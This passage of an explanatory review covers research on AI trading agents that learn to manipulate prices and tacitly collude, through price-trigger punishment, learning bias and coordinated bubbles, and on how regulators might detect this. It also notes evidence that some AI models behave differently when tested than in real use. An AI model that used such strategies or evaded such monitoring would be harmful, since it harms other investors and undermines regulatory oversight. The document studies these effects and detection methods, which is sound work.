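The main training run included a bonus for completing cycles, but the cycles also appeared when Zhou and colleagues retrained the institution without the bonus. The strategy did not depend on wash trading either. When they removed wash trading's effect on the price, the return rose slightly and the number of cycles fell.

To find out what caused the cycles, they replaced the simulation with two simplified equations, one for the price and one for the institution's holdings. With square-root impact, lasting cycles appeared once the institution's capital exceeded about 1.3% of the value of all freely traded shares. The cycles persisted even without the small investors' herding, but disappeared when impact was proportional.

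This is weaker support for "necessary" than the title suggests. The researchers didn't retrain the institution in a market with proportional impact, where it might have found another way to manipulate prices. They say the cycles disappeared because proportional impact was too weak when net demand was close to zero. By that reasoning, stronger proportional impact might bring them back. The paper also contradicts itself about small investors trading on their own, saying in one place that proportional impact always stabilizes their market and in another that it can destabilize it.

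Even if the claim about cycles is right, it doesn't cover manipulation in general. The institution still made money with capital of 1%, below the threshold for lasting cycles. Mizuta's AI trader and Byrd's agent traded in markets with no impact formula, and learned to manipulate them because other traders followed trends or relied on the order book.

The institution in the main simulation also started with capital worth a quarter of all freely traded shares. The model has no order book, so the institution's trades always go through at the formula's price. In a real market, it would need to find buyers for its shares over 130 days, and some of them might notice the pattern after a few cycles.

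Like Avalon's trades in Deckers, these trades are real, so a spoofing detector would miss them. An investigator would have to follow the institution's holdings through a full cycle of about 222 days. The institution held 14.6% of the shares at its peak, which would be hard to overlook unless the shares were spread across many accounts.

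## Trading agents that learn to collude, 2023–2026

The agents in the last section worked alone, but competing agents can also earn more by competing less, like the two market makers in the first section who kept their spread at four cents. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that programs that set the prices of competing products can learn to do this. The programs learned to charge high prices and to answer a price cut with cuts of their own, without exchanging messages.

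Collusion looks harder to learn in a financial market than in retail, because a shop can see its rival's price, while a trader usually sees only a market price that everybody's orders have moved. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that trading agents could learn it anyway. The first version of the paper, from November 2023, already reported this finding.

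### The simulated market

In each round, people trade a new asset that expires when the round ends. There are four kinds of participant:

- Two speculators know exactly what the asset will be worth. They buy if it is worth more than average and sell if it is worth less, choosing from 15 order sizes.
- Noise traders buy or sell a random amount, for reasons that have nothing to do with the asset's value.
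- A group of investors ignores news. They buy when the price is below the asset's average value and sell when it is above.
- A market maker sees the combined order of the speculators and noise traders, but can't tell them apart, and sets the price.

The more the speculators buy, the higher the price they pay, so each one's order reduces the other's profit.

Each speculator is a Q-learning agent. Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. The entry *Q*(*s*, *x*) is what the agent expects to earn, now and later, by placing order *x* in situation *s*. After each round, the agent updates the entry it has just used:

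new *Q*(*s*, *x*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *x*) + α × [π + ρ × max *Q*(*s*′, *x*′)].

- The situation *s* consists of the last round's price, the last round's asset value and the current asset value.
- π is the profit from this round.
- *s*′ is the situation in the next round, and max *Q*(*s*′, *x*′) is the highest estimate in the table for any order *x*′ in that situation.
- ρ is how much a dollar in the next round counts compared with a dollar now. It was 0.95 in the main experiments.
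- α, the forgetting rate, is the weight on the newest result. It was 0.01 in the main experiments.

Without the term for the next round, this is the learning rule from the first section, where α was 0.1.

At first, the agents place almost all their orders at random, then they gradually shift to choosing whichever order has the highest estimate. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped each run only when neither agent's strategy had changed for a million rounds. This took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

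### Measuring collusion

The measure of collusion compares the agents' average profit with two benchmarks:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit).

The competitive profit is what each speculator would earn if each chose the order that maximised its own profit. The cartel profit is what each would earn if they chose their orders to maximise their joint profit. A Δ of 0 means full competition, and 1 means a perfect cartel.

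This small example uses the same arithmetic as the model. Suppose a share trades at $10.00, and agents A and B both know it is worth $10.12. Every 100 shares they buy raise the price by one cent, and both pay the final price.

| A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | $10.06 | $18 | $18 |
| 400 | 300 | $10.07 | $20 | $15 |
| 400 | 400 | $10.08 | $16 | $16 |

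Under competition, each buys 400 shares, since neither can then earn more by changing only its own order. In a cartel, each would buy 300. If they earned $17.50 each on average, Δ would be 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

Dou and colleagues found a Δ of about 0.75 when there was little noise trading, which suggests behavior close to a perfect cartel. The agents' profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, but even a perfect cartel of two traders would earn only 12.5% above it.

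As noise increased, Δ fell and then rose again, making a U-shape. The two ends of the U have different causes.

### Low noise: a price that triggers aggressive trading

In the example, A can earn an extra $2 by buying 400 shares while B buys 300. Suppose both agents follow a rule: after any price above $10.06, buy 400 shares in each of the next two rounds. If A buys 400 while B buys 300, it earns $20 in that round and $16 in each of the next two, for a total of $52. Holding back for all three rounds would have earned it $54. Economists call the two aggressive rounds punishment, and the rule a price-trigger strategy.

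Collusion lasts only if the agents give enough weight to future profits, which ρ measures. At a ρ of 0.95, holding back is worth about $51.30 and breaking ranks about $49.60. If ρ were 0.5, collusion would collapse, because holding back would be worth $31.50 and breaking ranks $32. Δ also fell in the simulations when ρ was lower.

Nobody gave the agents such a rule, and they have no model of what a rival is doing. Dou and colleagues explain how trial and error can still produce it:

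1. While orders are mostly random, large orders earn more. Against a rival that is equally likely to buy 300 or 400 shares, buying 400 earns $18 on average and buying 300 earns $16.50.
2. When random orders become rare, both agents place large orders, so the last price is nearly always high. Profits are poor, and the agents' estimates for this situation fall.
3. Now and then both agents place small orders, and the next round begins with a moderate price. Placing a large order at this point leads back to the high price and poor profits, so its estimate keeps falling until it drops below the estimate for a small order. Both agents then place small orders after a moderate price, and earn more by doing so.

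A large order remains the best choice after a high price, which is why a deviation triggers aggressive trading.

In one of three tests that support this account, Dou and colleagues forced one trained agent to trade more aggressively for a single round. That agent earned more in that round and the other agent earned less. In the next round, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual.

Another test changed only the noise traders' order and left both agents alone. A change worth 0.25% of a typical speculator's order had no effect, on average, on what the agents did next. Changes of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to about equally aggressive trading, as expected if the agents were responding to whether the price had crossed a threshold. The agents couldn't tell that a noise trader had moved the price, so they "punished" each other for a move neither had caused.

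The most convincing test removed the last price from the agents' inputs, so the agents could no longer respond to a deviation, and Δ fell to zero.

Price triggers worked only when noise was very low. The published settings imply that a typical speculator's order was about 100 units, while a typical noise order in the main low-noise experiment was 0.1 units. Once noise orders reached about 3 units, price triggers were no longer the main cause of collusion. In real markets, a trader with private information usually relies on much larger flows of other people's orders to hide that information.

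This kind of collusion also requires many investors who ignore news. When there were few, the market maker focused on inferring the asset's true value from the orders it received. The speculators then had to trade cautiously anyway to avoid giving away what they knew, and the price revealed too little about their orders to work as a trigger.

### High noise: dropping aggressive orders too soon

When noise orders were about as large as a speculator's own, forcing one agent to trade aggressively raised its profit and lowered its rival's, but did not change how the rival traded. Δ was still around 0.7 even though the rival did not retaliate.

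Dou and colleagues attribute this to a bias in how the agents learn. Suppose an agent with a learning rate (α) of 0.1 estimates a profit of $18 from buying 300 shares and $20 from buying 400, ignoring future rounds. It buys 400, but noise traders happen to buy 1,500 at the same time and push the price up to $10.22. The agent loses $40, and its estimate for the large order drops to 0.9 × $20 − 0.1 × $40 = $14. It switches to the small order and now rarely buys 400 shares, so it has little chance to discover that $14 is too low.

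Good luck doesn't have the same lasting effect. If noise traders had sold 1,500 shares instead, the agent would have made $80, and its estimate would have risen to $26. It would then have kept buying 400 shares, and later results would have brought the estimate back down. Profits swing more on large orders, so the agent is more likely to abandon them after bad luck. Yang noted in conference slides discussing *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that several other studies had found the same caution in Q-learning agents, including one in which market makers failed to undercut each other.

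The bias depends on how much weight the agent gives its latest result. With an α of 0.01, the $40 loss would have lowered the estimate only to $19.40. This table shows Δ for each agent under high noise, when one or both used a very low α:

| | B's α is 0.001 | B's α is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A's α is 0.001 | A 0.2, B 0.2 | A 1.2, B 0.1 |
| A's α is 0.1 | A 0.1, B 1.2 | A 0.8, B 0.8 |

Two crude learners do well together, but either could profit by becoming more accurate. If both did, most of the extra profit would disappear. A trading firm that competes on software quality seems likely to make that change. Dou and colleagues reply that agents can also learn to choose α, and that pairs of agents in their experiments tended to settle on crude learning, but this result still requires both firms to leave the choice to an agent.

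The list of 15 order sizes is another reason for caution. It ran from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one, so two agents choosing from it at random would have a Δ of about 0.68. This matters less at low noise, because hiding the last price brought Δ down to zero, which random choice would not do. At high noise, a Δ of 0.7 is hard to distinguish from a failure to learn much. The results of 0.8 and 0.9 at higher forgetting rates are better evidence that the agents had learned to be too cautious.

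The two kinds of collusion also took money from different people:

| | Noise orders of 0.1 | Noise orders of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Each speculator's average profit | 54 | 54 |
| Loss of investors who ignore news | 108 | 88 |
| Loss of noise traders | about 0 | 20 |
| Response to a rival's aggressive order | Aggressive trading in the next round | None |
| Effect of a lower ρ | Less collusion | Almost none |

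Both made prices less informative and the market less liquid, meaning that an order of a given size moved the price further.

Between the two extremes, noise was too high for price triggers to work reliably but too low to produce a strong learning bias. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein says there was no collusion in this middle range. The 2025 paper makes a weaker claim, that profits there were lower but still above the competitive level.

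### Agents that plan ahead

Q-learning agents of this kind react to the current situation and don't plan a sequence of trades in advance. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarises a follow-up study in which the same three researchers gave agents a planning component. These agents learned to work together to push an asset's price beyond its fundamental value and profit from trend-followers.

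The simulated market needed several features for this to work. Some investors bought because the price had risen and sold because it had fallen. Other traders knew when the price was wrong but could not trade enough to correct it. There also had to be only a few informed speculators, so that each one's trades mattered. When trend-following was strong, the planning agents settled on a strategy like this:

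1. The asset's value rises, and the agents buy heavily at the same time.
2. The price overshoots the new value, and trend-followers buy.
3. The agents sell together while the price is still too high.
4. The price falls back to the asset's value.

They could do the same in reverse, driving a price too low and then buying.

The institution that Zhou and colleagues simulated followed a similar cycle, but it acted alone and could sell at any time. Two agents must each act as if the other won't sell early. Suppose they have pushed a $10 share to $12 and each holds 1,000 shares. Whoever sells first might get an average of $11.50, leaving the other with $10.50. Each agent therefore has an incentive to sell early, which grows with the bubble.

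Punishment is also less effective than in ordinary collusion, because if one agent fails to buy its share and no large bubble forms, the others have little to take away from it. Dou reports that the agents overcame both problems with "compounded" price triggers, a more elaborate version of the rule in the earlier experiments. The reactive Q-learning agents did not learn this strategy.

Goldstein considers this more worrying than the original result because it makes prices more volatile as well as less informative. It also depends more on how the victims behave. The strategy needs strong trend-following, among other conditions, and trend-followers who lost money in every bubble would eventually trade less or change their methods.

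### Is it collusion or just trading?

Bloomberg columnist Aaron Brown objected to the word "collusion". In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) counted 322 uses of the word and its variants in the Wharton paper's 44 pages. To collude is to have a secret agreement, usually for a wrongful purpose, but according to the paper's abstract there was no "agreement, communication, or intent". Brown asked how there could be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent.

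One can further object that any trader with private information keeps orders small, because large orders move the price and reveal what the trader knows. A trader who gives up a strategy after losing money on it is also behaving normally. Neither trader has done anything to a competitor, and a regulator that punished this behaviour would in effect be ordering people to take more risk.

The competitive benchmark already allows for the first kind of caution. In the example, a competitive trader buys 400 shares, although the share would still be worth more than its price if that trader bought 700. Only the further reduction from 400 to 300 counts towards Δ. At low noise, that reduction disappeared when the agents could no longer see the last price, so the usual reasons for caution can't explain it, and each agent held back because of how the other would respond.

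Brown's objection is much stronger when noise is high. The agents didn't respond to each other, and either could have traded aggressively and earned more without being punished. Both were cautious because their learning had the same flaw. This is closer to herding, with the shared flaw taking the place of shared data.

Dou and colleagues call their agents' behavior collusion because they define collusion broadly. Their definition requires profits above the competitive level and a chance for each agent to gain in the short term at the others' expense, but it does not require agents to punish each other. Other researchers use stricter definitions. Han (2022), in *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers*, simulated Q-learning market makers that also earned profits above the competitive level. These agents had no memory and so could not punish each other, and Han called the result "cooperation".

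People lose money whatever the behavior is called, but the name affects what a regulator could do. If the behavior depends on a threat of punishment, it might fall under competition law, although the law's usual requirement of an agreement would still be an obstacle. If it comes from shared caution, the remedy might be better or more varied software. Goldstein argues that regulators may need to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent when the traders are algorithms.

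### Would it happen in a real market?

Yang questioned whether anyone would train a trading agent for so long, whether there would be enough data, and whether market conditions would stay the same while it learned. A simple calculation supports these doubts. Dou and colleagues suggest treating the asset as an option or futures contract about to expire. If 1,000 such contracts expired every trading day, 20 million rounds would take about 79 years.

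Simulated training is much faster. Their largest experiments took up to six hours on 400 processor cores. But a firm training privately could not train its agent against its rivals' agents. The agents would have to arrive at compatible strategies separately or keep learning after entering the real market.

Goldstein is more confident, calling the results "quite credible" for real markets. Experiments on people always raise the question of whether the subjects would behave the same way outside the laboratory as in it. Goldstein thinks this concern is unlikely to arise with AI agents because they "do not know the difference between the two".

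They are credible as a description of the agents. A Q-learning agent follows the same rule wherever it runs, and it can't act differently because researchers are studying it. But Yang's doubts are about the market, where the same agent may face more noise, more rivals, different software and conditions that change before it has learned anything. In slides for the same talk, Goldstein (2026) makes the more modest and defensible claim that such experiments are "less subject to external validity concerns" than experiments on people.

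The agents' simplicity is another possible weakness. Q-learning updates only the estimate for the order it has just placed. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes research that traces collusion to this feature, including a proof that collusion can't arise if the agents update all their estimates at once. Dou and colleagues answer that updating every estimate would require an agent to know what the orders it didn't place would have earned, and so to have an accurate model of the market. Trading firms do estimate how their orders move prices, though, so real agents might fall somewhere between updating one estimate and updating all of them.

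*Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024), by Lillo and Macrì, found no consensus on whether such results are collusion or a by-product of agents that have not explored enough. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, tested this with more capable agents. Two agents each had to sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps, and every sale lowered the price for both. The agents used neural networks that could take past prices and their own past trades as input. They trained for 40,000 episodes, or 400,000 steps, far fewer than the Q-learning agents needed.

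All ten pairs had lower trading costs than competitive agents would. Koulouris and Campajola then forced one agent to sell a different amount at the first step, choosing an amount that would be profitable if the other agent didn't respond. The other agent sold faster over the next four steps, which pushed the price down while the first agent still had units to sell. In all 10,000 test cases, the first agent lost more from this response than it had gained by deviating.

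So punishment is not limited to simple Q-learning. But the responses were tiny, averaging less than about a tenth of a unit at each step, and the researchers had reduced random price movements almost to zero. Ordinary price changes would probably hide both the deviation and the response. Koulouris and Campajola also point out that the punishing agent could have earned more by responding less harshly. It may have learned to deter its rival, or its strategy may just have been imperfect.

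### Different agents and more of them

Most of the experiments used two agents with identical software. When Dou and colleagues varied the forgetting rates under low noise, Δ stayed between about 0.3 and 0.8, so the agents don't have to be exact copies to collude, though all of them still used Q-learning.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a Q-learning agent with an agent based on a DeepSeek language model in a game where both set prices. The agents did not sustain collusion in any of ten 1,000-round runs, even though the language model's output in one version of the test included the aim of keeping prices stable. Ten runs is a small sample, but the result suggests that variety in software could protect a market from collusion.

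*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), however, warns that agents with the same underlying model or similar training data may make the same errors. If many firms built their agents on a few popular models, a mistake like the excessive caution described above could spread without the firms choosing the same strategy.

Adding speculators gave mixed results. At low noise, Δ fell once there were four or more speculators. At high noise, the 2025 paper reports that Δ rose as their number grew from two to nine. The paper's theory predicts a fall, yet the paper describes this result as consistent with the theory, so one of these statements may be a mistake.

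Language-model agents have colluded in pricing games. Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* surveys experiments in which agents kept prices 15% to 25% above the competitive level without communicating. Collusion was stable between two agents, weaker among three or four, and difficult to sustain among five or more. These agents could see their rivals' prices, as the Nasdaq dealers could, so the experiments provide little evidence about markets where orders are anonymous. A language model might also behave differently if it could tell from its instructions that the market was simulated, which weakens Goldstein's argument as applied to language-model agents.

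### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes a study by Assad and colleagues, who found that profit margins rose gradually after stations adopted the software. The increase took a couple of years to appear, which is consistent with software that needs time to learn. But human petrol retailers have taken about as long to start colluding, so the delay doesn't show that the software learned to collude by itself.

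Petrol stations also display their prices to every driver and competitor, and they compete with the same few neighbours for years, whereas a trader may face hundreds of anonymous rivals who come and go within a day. The financial market most like petrol retail would have few dealers, visible quotes and little random trading.

No comparable study of trading agents exists. Goldstein explains that researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms, so they can't compare markets before and after learning agents arrive, as Assad and colleagues did with petrol stations. Dou and colleagues mention that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, so the technology is already in use. They also cite Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, as saying that high-speed trading machines were already showing cooperative behaviour, though his remark is not empirical evidence.

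## Testing for coordination when agents exchange no messages

Ordinary surveillance would find very little if two agents learned to hold back, as Dou and colleagues' agents did. Every order would be genuine, and if the agents belonged to different firms, there would be no account links or messages between them. Investigators would have to work out from the trading alone whether each agent trades as it does because of the other.

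Investigators could compare the agents' profits with those in a competitive market, force one agent to trade differently and see how the other responds, look for profits that an agent passed up, or wait for an outage or a new rival to disrupt the pattern.

### Comparing outcomes with a competitive market

An outcome screen compares spreads, trade sizes or profits with what competition would produce. Christie and Schultz used one to study Nasdaq quotes, and others were applied to Libor, so the method has a record on real market data, though the traders were people. Spreads and trade sizes are fairly easy to obtain, but calculating profits also requires each agent's trades and holdings.

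The screen works the same way however the agents came to hold back, so it could catch both the price triggers and the excessive caution that Dou and colleagues found. The competitive benchmark is harder to establish outside a simulation. Dou and colleagues could calculate competitive profits exactly because they had set the asset's value themselves.

In the example from the last section, a share trades at $10.00 and is worth $10.12, and every 100 shares that agents A and B buy raise the price by one cent for both. Each agent buys 400 shares and earns $16 if they compete, or buys 300 and earns $18 if they form a cartel. If investigators found both agents buying 300 every time, it would look like a perfect cartel.

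But A and B might both subscribe to the same forecast, which put the share's value at $10.09. An agent that believes this expects to earn $9 by buying 300 shares, and only $8 by buying 200 or 400. So 300 is the competitive order, and the agents still earn $18 each because the share was worth more than they thought. The same orders and profits fit full collusion or full competition, depending on a three-cent difference in what the agents believed.

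Market makers present a similar problem. They need a wider spread when they are likely to trade with someone better informed, and the firm itself usually has the best estimate of that cost. Investigators can instead compare markets, as Barclay did with companies that left Nasdaq. But if the same few agents trade in both markets, they may avoid competing in both, and the comparison will not reveal it. Collusion may also raise profits only slightly. The near-perfect cartel in Dou and colleagues' study earned only about 10% more than traders would under competition, so a benchmark for competitive profits that was 10% too high would hide the collusion completely.

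### Making one agent break the pattern

A response test avoids the benchmark by looking for punishment. An investigator with working copies of both programs could run one like this:

1. Let the programs trade in a simulated market until their behaviour settles, then stop them learning.
2. Run the market twice from the same starting point, with identical random orders from everyone else. In one of the runs, force A to buy 100 extra shares in a single round.
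3. Subtract one run from the other. Any difference in B's orders is a response to A, because nothing else changed.
4. Repeat this from thousands of starting points and average the results.

Suppose the colluding agents use the price trigger from the last section, so both buy 400 shares for two rounds after any price above $10.06. The table shows how many shares B buys in the run where A departs from its pattern, for four possible kinds of B:

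| Round | What A does | Price trigger | Too cautious after bad luck | Shared low forecast | Competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trades as usual | 300 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| 2 | Buys 100 extra | 300 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| 3 | Follows its own rule | 400 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| 4 | Follows its own rule | 400 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| 5 | Follows its own rule | 300 | 300 | 300 | 400 |

With the price trigger, B's return to 300 shares in round 5 matters as much as its earlier aggressive buying. If B had only adapted to a rival that now buys 400 shares, it would keep buying 400, since that is its most profitable reply.

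The test misses collusion that comes from learning bias. The overcautious B does nothing, A keeps the extra $2 it earned in round 2, and the result looks the same as it would for honest agents with a shared forecast. This gap is serious because the collusion that appeared under heavy noise came from learning bias, and real markets are more likely to have heavy noise.

A response test can also raise a false alarm. B might treat the higher price as a sign that somebody has good news, buy more in the next round, and stop when the price settles. To check for this, the investigator can repeat the test with A buying 100 shares fewer than usual. B would then buy less if it follows prices, but would carry on as before if it has a price trigger, because the price never reached the trigger.

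The test also depends on the simulator. The simulated public has to react to orders much as real investors do, and the agents have to behave as they would outside the simulator. Language-model agents may not meet the second condition. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, cited evidence that some AI models behave differently in testing than in real life.

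Dou and colleagues ran their response tests in simulations, as did Koulouris and Campajola. The closest real-market equivalent is the Nasdaq lawyers' experiment with odd-eighth quotes. The lawyers had calls to monitor, and a live test without them would be much harder to interpret. A simulator can isolate responses as small as those of Koulouris and Campajola's agents by repeating the same random orders, which is impossible in a real market.

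### Looking for profits an agent passed up

The overcautious agent does leave evidence, because it passes up profit round after round. It earns $18 by buying 300 shares when it could have earned $20 by buying 400. Economists call the $2 difference regret. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Jason Hartline and co-authors proposed that regulators audit sellers' pricing programs by measuring regret. A good learning program should eventually stop passing up easy profits, so a program whose regret never fades is either poorly designed or holding back for some other reason.

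Suppose a seller charges price *p*ₜ in round *t*, and *u*ₜ(*p*) is what it would have earned at price *p* if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. Its calibrated regret over *T* rounds is, in essence, the largest value of

(1/*T*) × the sum over all rounds of [*u*ₜ(σ(*p*ₜ)) − *u*ₜ(*p*ₜ)]

that any replacement rule σ can produce. A replacement rule swaps one price for another wherever the seller used it, for example "charge $3 whenever you charged $4, and change nothing else". The program passes if its calibrated regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds add up.

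A simpler measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's earnings with those from one fixed price in every round. The two market makers from the first section show why this is too lenient. Suppose B quotes a four-cent spread on half of all days and a two-cent spread on the others, and A always matches it. The table shows A's daily earnings, ignoring costs:

| | What A earned | Always 2 cents | Always 3 cents | Always 4 cents |
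|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days when B quotes 4 cents | $200 | $200 | $300 | $200 |
| Days when B quotes 2 cents | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Average | $150 | $150 | $150 | $100 |

No fixed spread would have beaten A's average of $150, so its best-in-hindsight regret is zero. But if A had quoted three cents whenever it quoted four, it would have averaged $200, so its calibrated regret is $50 a day. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) also found that if a program meets only the lenient best-in-hindsight standard, an opponent can manipulate it into charging more than the competitive price.

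Regulators seldom know a seller's costs. The 2024 paper therefore allows for a range of costs and calculates a "plausible" regret, which can't exceed the true regret as long as the true cost is within the range. This protects honest sellers, but it also makes colluding ones harder to detect. If A's cost might be as high as two cents for each share it buys and resells, its $50 of regret disappears, because at that cost A would have made $100 on the four-cent days whether it quoted four cents or three.

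Regulators also can't observe what a seller would have earned at prices it didn't charge. The original audit worked only for programs that sometimes tried every possible price. The 2025 version drops this requirement and calculates the highest regret compatible with the records, so a seller fails if its records don't rule out high regret. Hartline and colleagues showed that any audit that reliably fails programs with lasting regret must be at least this strict.

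### Would a regret test work for securities?

A regret test could catch more than a response test, since the agents in the example pass up $2 a round whether they hold back because of a price trigger or a learning bias. But the two honest agents with the low forecast also pass up $2 a round. They did the best they could with what they knew, but in hindsight they too should have bought 400 shares. An auditor could clear them by judging their orders against the forecast they used, but would need access to that forecast.

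Failing the test shows that an agent keeps making a mistake it could have corrected, which is weaker than showing coordination. Hartline and his co-authors suggest that their approach points towards a per se rule, which prohibits conduct regardless of its purpose or effect in each case. Such a rule may be reasonable for shop prices, but in securities trading it could make poor forecasting an offence.

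Trading also doesn't divide neatly into separate rounds. A fund that spreads a large purchase over a day gives up some profitable trades in the morning to get a better price in the afternoon. The basic calculation would count those missed trades as regret. A market maker's costs can change from second to second, so the range of plausible costs would have to be wide.

Random price movements also make testing harder, especially for an auditor who doesn't know exactly how orders move the price. Suppose that in every round noise traders either buy or sell 1,500 shares, moving the price by 15 cents. An auditor who knows exactly how orders move the price can recalculate each round as if the agent had bought 400 shares instead of 300. The extra profit averages $2 and swings by $15 either way, so about 225 rounds would distinguish it from zero (using the common threshold of two standard errors).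 An auditor without that knowledge would have to compare rounds in which the agent bought 300 shares with rounds in which it bought 400, and would need more than 5,600 of each, though an overcautious agent may hardly ever buy 400.

Both papers deal with sellers who set prices, so for securities the regret test is still only a proposal.

### Waiting for something to change

In a natural experiment, something outside the investigator's control changes the market, and the investigator compares behaviour before and after. The Nasdaq dealers' sudden switch in May 1994 was one, and the study of German petrol stations used the arrival of pricing software in a similar way. Both cases provided real data, but neither involved learning agents in a securities market.

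The entry of a new agent is informative because collusion and competition predict price changes of different sizes. Suppose a third trader joins A and B in buying the $10.12 share:

| How A and B traded before | Price they pushed the share to | Price after the third trader joins |
|---|---|---|
| Competing | $10.08 | $10.09 |
| Colluding, until the newcomer breaks it up | $10.06 | $10.09 |
| Colluding, and the newcomer joins in | $10.06 | $10.06 |
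| Competing, but with a forecast of $10.09 that the newcomer shares | $10.06 | about $10.07 |

A jump of three cents would be good evidence that A and B had been holding back, unless the newcomer brought a better forecast that the others quickly copied. A small change or none is much harder to interpret. Firms also choose when to enter a market, and may enter just as trading conditions are changing for other reasons.

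Outages are closer to random, but an outage that takes A offline leaves B without a rival, so B could charge more whether or not the two had been colluding. A fault that hides recent prices from the agents but lets them keep trading would be more useful, because it resembles the experiment in which Dou and colleagues removed the last price and collusion vanished. But their agents had millions of rounds to learn without that price. An agent in a ten-minute outage would probably follow old habits or a safety rule, so an unchanged spread would prove little.

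Retraining may offer the best opportunity to test for coordination. Suppose a firm updates its agent in 20 shares but not in 20 similar ones. The average spread falls from 4.0 to 3.0 cents in the first group and from 4.0 to 3.8 cents in the second. The investigator can attribute 0.2 cents of the first group's fall to the market as a whole and 0.8 cents to the update. If rivals at first respond aggressively in the updated shares, but spreads return to 4.0 cents over the following weeks, this would suggest the agents have again learned to hold back. If every firm's spread changes on the day a common supplier updates its model, herding is more likely.

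There may not be many such events to study yet. Breeden said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that, in a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46% of responding financial firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover every use of agents, so the share for trading alone could be quite different.

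### Separating herding from collusion

Language models can trade alike without any contact with each other. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They estimated how strongly each model's orders followed the gap, subtracted that part from the orders, and compared the remainders.

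If the leftover parts of *N* models' orders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

Averaging over more models reduces only the part of the variance that the models don't share. The variance for a single model was 0.021, and 0.010 of it couldn't be averaged away, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between models. The models were correlated even though they answered separately and had no rival to respond to. A surveillance team looking for traders whose orders moved together could easily have mistaken them for a colluding ring.

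Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If this is right, firms won't avoid herding just by choosing different suppliers. But the 21 pairs were drawn from seven models, with each model in six pairs, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest.

An investigator could use the same method to set a baseline by measuring how alike two programs' orders are when each trades alone. The investigator could then put both programs in one market and measure again. Only the increase over the baseline could come from their interaction.

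In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues filled a simulated market with copies of one model at a time. When all the copies read commentary claiming that the share's estimated value was 25–30% too high, price errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Many agents sold a share that was already too cheap, which on a price chart might look like an organised attack. With neutral commentary, every order they placed pushed the price towards its true value. Changing the shared input was enough to change the behaviour, so there was no need to suppose that the agents were coordinating. (The misleading comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so some of them may simply have been following instructions.)

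Changing the input can't rule out collusion, though, because colluding agents read the news too. The response test separates them from a herd. If B reacts when A trades more aggressively while the forecast stays fixed, a shared forecast can't explain the reaction. Two overcautious learners would pass this test, as a herd would, because B wouldn't react to A.

Some agents react to each other without giving up any immediate gains. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, simulated AI investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a mutual fund, where each may leave because others are leaving. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model agents in finance, describes another case, in which a falling price triggers many agents' automatic sell orders at once. A response test would detect strong reactions in both cases. To show collusion, the investigator would also have to show that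 the agents were giving up immediate gains before the reaction and resumed doing so afterwards.

How long disturbances last might help with a first sorting of agents by type. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained different types of agent and found that herd-followers produced the most frequent but shortest episodes of stress, while manipulators produced the fewest but longest. However, Zheng gave each type its own reward, so the types were known in advance, and none was designed to collude.

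### The Bank of England's simulations

In April 2026 the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the Bank was working with international partners on how AI agents might affect trading, focusing on herding that could worsen a sell-off.

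The work became public in June as Project Logos, a collaboration between the Bank, Germany's Bundesbank and two centres of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. According to *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026), the partners are building a simulated market in which language-model agents act as portfolio managers. They will compare how these agents and managers with fixed rules allocate money under the same controlled conditions, and look for what strengthens or weakens correlated decisions. They also plan to run tests under stress, test ways to change the agents' behaviour, and produce a proof of concept and a report.

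Breeden said the simulations could help decide whether markets need guardrails, such as a circuit breaker or kill switch, to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. Business Quarter described the project as still under way on 27 November 2026, and the partners don't appear to have published any results.

The published plans concentrate on herding, although Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that autonomous trading agents could behave collusively (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Comparing language models with fixed-rule managers could show that the models make more similar decisions, but not whether they restrain themselves because of one another. To test for such restraint, the researchers would need to force one agent to depart from its strategy and record how the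 others respond. BIS intends the simulator to be reusable, so they could add this test later. They would probably also need to add market makers, since portfolio managers allocating money have less reason to hold back for a rival's sake than two firms competing over a spread.

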